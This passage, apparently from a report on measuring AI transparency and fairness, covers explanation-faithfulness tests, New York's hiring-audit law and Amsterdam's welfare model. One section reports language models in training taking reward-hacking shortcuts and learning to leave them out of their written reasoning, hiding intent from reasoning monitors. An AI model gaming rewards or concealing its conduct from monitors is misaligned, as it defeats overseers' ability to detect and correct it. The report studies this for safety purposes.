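On these averages, the researchers' scheme meets six cutoffs and narrowly misses the seventh. Only 19.5% of its runs reached the managed level, because that level requires meeting all seven. Many more would have reached it if any six were enough. The generic scheme misses all seven cutoffs and never reached the managed level, but its first four misses are small. With cutoffs of 75%, 50%, 16 days and 13%, it would have met four of the seven on average, with no change to the hospital.

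Prakash and colleagues trace most of their cutoffs to expert judgement or assumption. *Audit-as-code*, which proposes a scoring framework for AI governance, acknowledges that its own weights and thresholds are policy parameters rather than universal constants.

The comparison between schemes depends even more on the researchers' starting assumptions. They assumed that their own scheme, when fully working, would detect between 78% and 92% of problems of each type, and that the generic one would detect 25% to 50%. They also assumed that their scheme would rise from 50% of its full effectiveness in the first month to 97% in the sixth, averaging 78%. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by that average gives 61% to 72%. The simulation reported 62% to 74%, so on this point its 1,000 runs per hospital added almost nothing to the simple multiplication.

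Statistical tests don't help here. All 105 comparisons between arrangements were highly significant, but that only shows the differences are too large to be flukes of the random draws. Anyone who codes one scheme to catch more problems than another can make the difference significant by running the program enough times. Prakash and colleagues partly accept this and say they put more weight on effect sizes, but the assumptions determine those too.

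Their sensitivity tests are more informative, though they don't directly vary the most important input, the detection rates of their own scheme. When they changed how often problems arise and how fast the number of agents grows, the scheme still cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. This is expected because more frequent problems raise incidents under every arrangement. They also tested slower adoption, which has a similar effect to lower detection rates. When the scheme stalled at 74% of its full strength, incidents in the medium hospital rose from 0.111 per agent per month to 0.186.

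Prakash and colleagues say that stalling erases about 80% of the benefit, but the loss appears smaller when calculated from their figures. If 0.111 is a 60% reduction, the rate without governance is about 0.28. The full gain is then about 0.167, and stalling erases 0.075 of it, or roughly 45%. That is still a large loss from a modest change in one assumption, so hospitals have good reason to find out how well such controls work in practice.

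Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the share of ownerless agents predicted the following month's incidents when there was no governance. The results were less predictable from the simulation's inputs than their other findings. The correlation was 0.60 in the medium hospital, which would make the share a useful warning sign. It was about −0.47 in the large hospital, possibly because incidents had levelled off while the number of ownerless agents kept growing. This indicator of accountability therefore did not reliably predict harm, even in a simulation whose rules the researchers set.

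Prakash and colleagues describe their results as projections and want to calibrate them in real hospitals. A pilot hospital could start by planting harmless faults, such as a test agent with no owner, and counting how many each scheme catches.

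## Experiments on scores for explanations and stated reasoning

A log entry shows that a system refused an applicant, but not why. Some researchers therefore score transparency by testing the explanation that comes with a decision, instead of counting what a company logs or publishes. The explanation may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a heat map over a picture, or the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.

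### Faithful, stable and sparse

Most of these scores are for feature attribution, a family of methods that give each input, or feature, a number for its importance to one prediction. Faithfulness is how well those numbers reflect what the model relied on. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A common stability score is the average change in the explanation after adding a little random noise to the input. Sparsity is how few features the explanation names.

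An explanation can be stable and sparse without being faithful. Software that gave "experience" as the reason for every hiring decision would score perfectly on stability and sparsity, however the model worked. Faithfulness is harder to score because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered would not need to estimate their importance.

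Explanations usually have no known correct answer to be compared with, so researchers have proposed several substitute checks, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes are not equivalent. One checks whether the importance numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for a reference input. Some methods pass this check by design, even if they assign the numbers to the wrong features. Two other checks are comprehensiveness, the fall in the output when the top features are removed, and sufficiency, the fall when only those features are kept.

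Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can contradict each other. Suppose a model passes anyone who has a forklift licence or an equivalent certificate, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the licence gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because the licence alone is enough to pass. It gets zero for comprehensiveness, because the applicant still passes without it.

### A deletion test on one applicant

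The deletion test extends comprehensiveness to the whole ranking. The tester replaces the features with a neutral value one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output at the start and after each replacement. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a low average over all the steps is a good score. The insertion test starts with a blank input and restores the features one at a time, highest-ranked first, so a high average is a good score.

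Imagine that the warehouse company's model uses only three features:

mark = 4 × years of experience + 20 × forklift licence (1 or 0) + 5 × number of references

An applicant with ten years' experience, a licence and two references gets 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 marks, just enough for an interview. Explanation A ranks features by how many marks each contributed (experience, licence, references). Explanation B ranks them by how many marks one more unit of each would add (licence, references, experience). The tester can fill the gaps left by removed features with zeros or with the average applicant's values, which are nine years, 0.25 of a licence (a quarter of applicants have one) and one reference.

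| Features masked | A, filled with zeros | B, filled with zeros | A, filled with averages | B, filled with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One | 30 | 50 | 66 | 55 |
| Two | 10 | 40 | 51 | 50 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 27.5 | 40.0 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

Explanation A scores better when the test uses zeros and B scores better when it uses averages, although the model is the same and both explanations describe it correctly. Using zeros compares the applicant with someone who has no experience or licence, while using averages compares them with a typical rival, who has nearly as much experience but probably no licence. A rejected applicant might reasonably want either comparison, or might want to know what to improve. The test gives a single faithfulness score, which doesn't determine which of these questions the explanation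 was supposed to answer.

### Fill values and unnatural pictures

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that this happens with linear models in general. When the tester replaces deleted inputs with zeros, a group of methods that includes multiplying each input by its weight, as explanation A does, gets the best possible deletion scores. When the tester adds random noise instead, methods based on the weights alone score best.

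They then tested more than 15 explanation methods on a standard image-recognition network, using over 2,000 photographs and several fill values, such as noise, a single colour and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill. A developer who wants a particular method to rank first can therefore look for a fill that favours it, just as a developer can look for a split of the data that improves the result of a fairness test.

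The insertion test gave much steadier rankings across 11 fills, but for a worrying reason. The test starts from a picture made entirely of fill, unlike anything the network saw in training, and about 80% of the score builds up while the picture is still very unnatural. Picard and colleagues think the test mostly favours methods that make the picture recognisable again in the fewest steps. If so, the insertion score is fairly reliable but measures something other than faithfulness.

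No existing fill both removed the information and kept the pictures natural. The fills that removed the most information produced the strangest pictures. With most fills, the network still classified a picture containing only the fill as some object with high confidence. Picard and colleagues improved the trade-off by designing a new fill for each network, but deletion scores are harder to compare between networks if each needs its own fill.

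### Retraining on the damaged pictures

An earlier remedy, which Hooker and colleagues called "remove and retrain" (ROAR), was to train a new network on damaged pictures. They masked the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest in every training and test picture, trained the network from scratch on the masked training pictures, and measured its accuracy on the masked test pictures. If the explanation method had found the pixels that mattered, the new network should have low accuracy.

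Their control experiment gives the best evidence that the ordinary deletion test misleads. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, masking a random 90% of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with masked images.

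They also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were removed.

The main experiment compared 18 variants of explanation methods on three collections of pictures, with five networks trained for each condition. Three common methods, including the widely used integrated gradients, did no better than masking pixels at random, and usually did worse. They also failed to beat a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. Averaging many noisy copies of an explanation, a popular way of making heat maps look cleaner, did not help in its usual form. Two variants, squaring the copies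 before averaging them and measuring how much they varied, did far better than chance.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a serious drawback of retraining, which is that the network being tested is no longer the one the explanation was about. Suppose a hiring model relies on the forklift licence and ignores the certificate, but nearly everyone with one has the other. An explanation that names the licence is correct, but if a tester deletes the licence column and retrains, the new model can learn to use the certificate and lose almost no accuracy, so the explanation gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much information the data lose, which is related to what the original model relied on but not the same. Hooker and colleagues mask features in several stages partly to catch this problem, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last duplicate is gone.

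A later survey, *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), also warns about correlated features. It reports Rong and colleagues' finding that retraining tests rank explanation methods inconsistently, depending on whether the tester removes the most or least important pixels first. Rong and colleagues proposed a variant called ROAD that avoids 99% of the computation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) then reported a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, meaning that a heat map's score depends partly on how blurred it is.

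### Explanations trained to pass the test

Developers still use deletion and insertion scores. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) includes both among its nine metrics and fills masked pixels with the dataset's average colour. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP, one of the best-known explanation methods, had a lower average insertion score than a random ranking. That test replaced missing values with random ones, and given what Picard and colleagues found, it would be premature to dismiss SHAP before someone repeats the comparison with other fills.

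Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, went further and made the score itself the training target. Their system leaves the original model untouched and trains a second network to produce rankings that do well on the insertion curve. If c(i) measures how close the model's output is to the original once the i most important of d features are visible, the quantity to maximise is the average:

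(c(1) + c(2) + … + c(d)) / d

Møller and colleagues report that the system did well on measures other than its target, although Goodhart's law suggests that such a system might do badly on them. Its explanations scored higher than those of rival methods on faithfulness and did well on stability. They also passed a randomisation test, in which the tester scrambles the model's weights and checks that the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. The stability and randomisation checks differ enough from the target to provide some evidence that the system did not improve on the target alone. Another check finds the smallest set of features whose removal matters. It relies on masking, as the insertion score does, so it would probably share any fault in that score.

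Møller and colleagues state that the ranking is guaranteed to be best at every length only if the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1. A hypothetical model could break this condition by giving 30 marks for a driving licence and 50 for a forklift licence and a safety certificate together, but nothing for either of those alone. The best single feature to keep would be the driving licence, but the best pair would be the other two, so no ranked list could give both, however high its score.

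### Clear models and missed mistakes

Even a completely faithful explanation may not help its reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. Some saw a "clear" model, with its formula on the screen, and others saw a "black box" that gave only its prediction. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in almost every case, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

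The first of three measures was how well people could guess the model's prediction before seeing it. People with the clear two-feature model did significantly better than everyone else. Its formula, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, was simple enough to learn.

The second measure was how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments, where it was usually more accurate than they were. People did not follow the clear two-feature model significantly more closely than the eight-feature black box. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one, but the second and third experiments found no significant advantage either. The third also measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who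 starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and ends at $1 million has a weight of 0.5.

The third was whether people corrected a large mistake. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did the clear model make the mistake harder to correct? |
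|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

People who could see exactly why the model was wrong were worse at correcting it in three of the four experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the unusual number of bathrooms. People with the clear model may also have worked out its inflated prediction before making their own estimate, and then stayed too close to that figure. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which removed the guessing stage. That result and the success of the warning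 both favour the attention explanation.

The formula shown to participants was the model itself, so it was perfectly faithful by any sensible definition. A transparency score based on faithfulness would have ranked the clear model first, while a score based on how well people caught errors would often have ranked it last. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and a professional valuer might have spotted the extra bathrooms with or without a formula. The experiments also cover only one kind of model and one task. They are still good evidence that a designer cannot assume an explanation will help people notice errors. They also suggest two simple measures worth testing elsewhere, which are asking people for their own estimate first and flagging unusual cases.

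A regulator might also want a clear model for reasons unrelated to these results, such as confirming that it doesn't use race. The researchers themselves found the model's weakness by reading its formula, so they knew to invent an apartment with three bathrooms.

### When a model writes out its reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks more like an explanation than a heat map does, and readers can easily take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. To score its faithfulness, a tester can change something that ought to influence the answer and check whether the text mentions it.

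Suppose a tester gives a language model 200 job applications twice, once with the applicant's date of birth and once without. The recommendation changes in 40 cases, and the written reasoning mentions age in 10 of those, so the admission rate is 25%. The 160 unchanged cases don't count because there is no sign that age made a difference. The tester needs to run each version several times, since language models sometimes change their answers by chance.

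*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means collecting the reward in training without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

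Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The 61% refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start the figures would be roughly:

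| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On that assumption, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, far less than the number of suspicious words, perhaps because it mentioned many of them more briefly or in different terms. The number of shortcuts it took without mentioning them would have roughly quadrupled. A score based on counting suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model's conduct was getting worse.

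Google's evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions is fairly strong, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the part of training that gave the penalty. This comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The result can also occur without any intention to deceive, because training makes penalised text rarer, and leaving a sentence out is usually easier than learning to do the task properly.

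The 36.4% figure comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so it is not an estimate of how often Gemini 4 Argon hides a shortcut. But OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had already found in 2025 that training against a monitor of the written reasoning improved behaviour when the pressure was light. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* recounts that, under enough pressure, the models learned to hide their intent. Together, the two cases make it likely that the problem is general, though they don't show how much pressure it takes.

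Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy keeps the text more useful for monitoring but doesn't make it complete. At the start of the run, the reasoning already left 11.2% of shortcuts unmentioned, and Google could count those only because it could also detect shortcuts by examining the solutions. An admission rate covers only the influences that a tester has planted or found by other means.

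## Fairness scores in public use: hiring audits in New York and welfare checks in Amsterdam

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody's job or income depended on the score. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish impact ratios for some hiring software, though the law doesn't require any particular score. That same summer, Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applicants after adjusting it to meet a fairness target. Officials treated fairness as a condition for continuing, and they stopped when they could not show that the model met it.

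### Which employers need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it and let them request a different selection process, though the law doesn't require employers to agree.

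Whether software counts as such a tool depends on how the employer uses it. The tool has to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interprets that phrase narrowly. Software qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

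Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, an interview 30% and experience 30%. The employer needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. A second employer that uses the same software but gives the score 40%, the interview 40% and experience 20% doesn't need one, since the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

Few recruiters work with explicit percentages, so most real cases are less clear. A recruiter who receives 500 CVs sorted by score may read only the first 50 and still feel that the choice was entirely human. The software has in effect rejected 450 people, but the employer can describe the score as one consideration among several, and is the first to judge whether that description is right.

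### How auditors calculate the ratio

When a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares each group's selection rate, as the imaginary warehouse company did. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it.

The median can be a poor guide to who gets hired. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The audit would give women a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the law would not require anyone to publish that figure.

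Auditors must make separate calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations guard against the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues described. The law doesn't require calculations for age or disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still have excellent published ratios.

The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. These are some of its results:

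| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 0.979 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 0.84 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 0.789 |

The last ratio is the only one below 0.8 in the example, and it depends on very few people. If the employer had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would remove this group and raise the lowest ratio to 0.806. The auditor would still have to publish the omitted group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio. The calculations also exclude another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown.

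The example also contains a mistake. It gives Hispanic applicants an overall selection rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.97, but elsewhere it gives Hispanic men a rate of 43.9% and Hispanic women 43.2%. A group's overall rate can't be that far above the rates for both its men and its women. Using the separate figures gives a ratio of about 0.84. The mistake does no harm in an invented example, but readers could make the same check on a real audit.

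Several employers can share one audit of the same tool if they contribute any past data they have. Pooling the data makes the sample larger but can hide a problem at one company. For example, an employer that selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.50. If the other employers in the audit select 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.95, and the first employer can publish that figure as its own.

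### A score without a pass mark

Local Law 144 requires an audit even for a tool with no disparity between groups, but it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.30 would comply. The consultancy Pivot Point Security (2026) notes that the law doesn't specify what must happen if an audit finds bias. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* describes any ratio below 0.80 as a flag for possible adverse impact, but that cutoff comes from the federal four-fifths rule, not from the city's law. The federal government has withdrawn that rule, but the city's calculation still stands because the city wrote the formula into its own rules. The list of groups is less secure because the city took it from a federal reporting form.

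The penalties apply to missing audits and notices. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000, a serious sum for a small firm but probably not for a bank.

Rejected applicants can still sue under other discrimination laws, and a low published ratio might help their case. An employer that expects a low ratio therefore has a reason to avoid publishing it.

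### Few audits, and nearly all of them good

Few employers appear to have published audit results or notices. Soon after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. In the largest search, described in *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

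The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, might use it in a way that falls outside the definition, might have posted a report that the students missed, or might be violating the law. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these is true, because that depends on how much weight the employer gives the software. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

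The same discretion affects the audits that do appear. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, and they suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies may be part of the reason. In a hypothetical group of 100 employers with hiring software, 60 have ratios above 0.8 and 40 have ratios below it. If ten of the first group and only one of the second publish accurate audits, 91% of the published audits show ratios above 0.8, compared with 60% across all the employers. But published scores would also be good if most hiring tools treated groups fairly evenly, and the published audits alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

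In 2024 Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and others working under New York's hiring-audit law. They reported that lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software suppliers. They also found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The interviewees knew the process firsthand, though some sell audits and would gain from a broader law.

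The published figures were supposed to help applicants, but *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the student investigation, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Even an applicant who finds a ratio of 0.84 doesn't learn why the software rejected them, and may have no better employer to apply to.

### The state audits the city

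DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA. These findings suggest that the city's count of violations was much too low, even among companies it had chosen to examine. They don't show how many of the tools were biased, because they concern the rules on audits and notices.

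The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, gives part of the explanation. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and it handled complaints badly. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain, and employers that publish nothing are the most likely to escape notice.

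The audit appeared in December 2025 and, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), made 13 recommendations. The city agreed to most of them and promised more active enforcement. In January, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advised companies not to assume that an existing audit meets the law's requirements, and suggested that they consider a review with outside lawyers under legal privilege, which keeps the findings confidential. That is sensible advice for a company, but it means that stricter enforcement may first lead companies to learn about problems privately, and only later lead to more public scores. RiskTemplate's guide, from April 2026, still describes the same annual audits and fines.

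### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had strong reasons to take bias seriously. Over six years, the Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that built risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes what the city did next.

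When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators. They may demand bank statements, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit their home without warning. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the initial check, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since recipients must repay any money they should not have received. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

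Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that is fairly easy to inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and set the decision cutoff at a risk score of 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the training data. Investigators had marked more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the marking was open to subjective interpretation, so the model learned from staff opinions as well as applicants' errors.

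### Four measures of one model

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It therefore chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everybody in that group. This differs from the false positive rate, which divides by only those people whose applications were in order. Lighthouse Reports calculated both, along with two other measures, for the first version of the model:

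| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict, which arises here because the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Those percentages depend on city staff's judgement, so some of the difference may itself be bias.

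The city's choice of false positive share also made the gap look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among people whose applications were in order, they were 1.7 times as likely. Someone whose application was in order would probably care more about the second figure.

Two groups can have equal false positive shares even when people with correct applications face very different risks of an unnecessary investigation. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 80 correct applications in the first and 40 in the second. If the model wrongly flags eight people in each group, both have a false positive share of 8%. But someone with a correct application has a 10% chance of an unnecessary investigation in the first group and a 20% chance in the second.

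The measure has a practical advantage because officials can calculate it by checking only the people the model flagged. They already know how many people are in each group. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also have to investigate people the model had cleared to find out how many of their applications were correct.

### Removing one bias and finding another

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model, and found that their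 mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. As a simplified example, suppose the training data hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of them marked for investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them marked. The team could count each marked Western case as 1.25 cases and each marked non-Western case as 0.83, then swap these weights for unmarked cases. Both groups would then have 50 marked cases out of 100, and the model would be less likely to associate signs of a non-Western nationality with error.

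In tests, this brought the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants close together. The city's internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap in the share of flags that were mistakes grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents, which the journalists found by running their own tests.

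A more accurate model could narrow several of these gaps at once, although Smart Check didn't. Lighthouse Reports says it is mathematically guaranteed that narrowing one gap widens another, but the impossibility results don't prove that much.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, this time with consequences for the people flagged. The pattern of mistakes reversed:

| | Nationality | Sex |
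|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More mistakes against Dutch applicants | More mistakes against women |
| First model | More against non-Dutch applicants (about 30%) | More against men (14%) |
| Corrected model in tests | About equal | Gap remained |
| Corrected model in the pilot | More against Dutch applicants | More against women (22%) |

The model also sent more people for investigation than the old process, although it was supposed to send fewer, and was barely better at finding real errors. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data where more than half of the cases deserved investigation. Raising the cutoff would have been easy, but nobody has a good explanation for why the bias changed direction.

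Chance may explain part of the difference. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A figure 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, a gap of 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error running from about −0.9 to 5.3, so a gap that size could appear even if the model treated both sexes alike. But if the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% difference would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. A pilot of this size was therefore too small either to prove modest bias reliably or to rule it out.

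The city describes the pilot more favourably. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the model seemed to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight on performance because they published their method and the underlying counts. But they couldn't see individual records, so the city ran their tests and sent back totals. When the city repeated parts of the analysis, it did not get exactly the same results. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model had replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. According to both accounts, officials could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

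An old score can also stay in public view after the evidence no longer supports it. *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. But a version dated September 2025, two years after the pilot, still says the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The objection from welfare recipients

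The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021 city staff also presented the model to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and removed some variables, including age, in response to its comments. In March 2022 the council nevertheless advised the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that analysing so much personal data was out of proportion when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

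Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. He also doubted, on moral grounds, that a government should use other people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect, and adjusting the training data could not resolve that objection.

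The city went ahead with the pilot. Members of the elected city council heard about it only in the month it was due to start, after years of work. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council backed the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

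### Did measurement work?

On one reading, Amsterdam's fairness testing worked. The city chose a definition of fairness, tested the model against it, found a problem that nobody would have noticed from reading individual files, and ended the project after about 1,600 applications. The testing also exposed bias among caseworkers that predated the model. Rotterdam, by contrast, told journalists that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

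The other reading is that the city spent years and half a million euros finding the discrimination that the Participation Council had warned of in March 2022. The council had not predicted that the bias would be against Dutch applicants and women, but most of its case did not depend on which group was treated worse. The fairness gap can be zero whether a city needlessly investigates 1% of every group or 30%, so the score can't show whether so many investigations are justified. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) takes this objection further and calls risk profiling a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, takes a middle position and would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions.

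The second reading is right about the limits of the score, but abandoning the model did not end the profiling. Amsterdam went back to letting caseworkers decide whom to suspect, and their mistakes had followed much the same pattern as the model's in the pilot. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. To avoid relying on suspicion, the city would have to check everybody, nobody or a random sample. Until 2007 it visited every applicant's home, which was equal treatment in a sense, but intrusive.

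De Zwart suggested using the technology differently, to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The model would still make mistakes and need testing for groups it overlooked, but someone it wrongly picked out might get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

### Measuring the caseworkers

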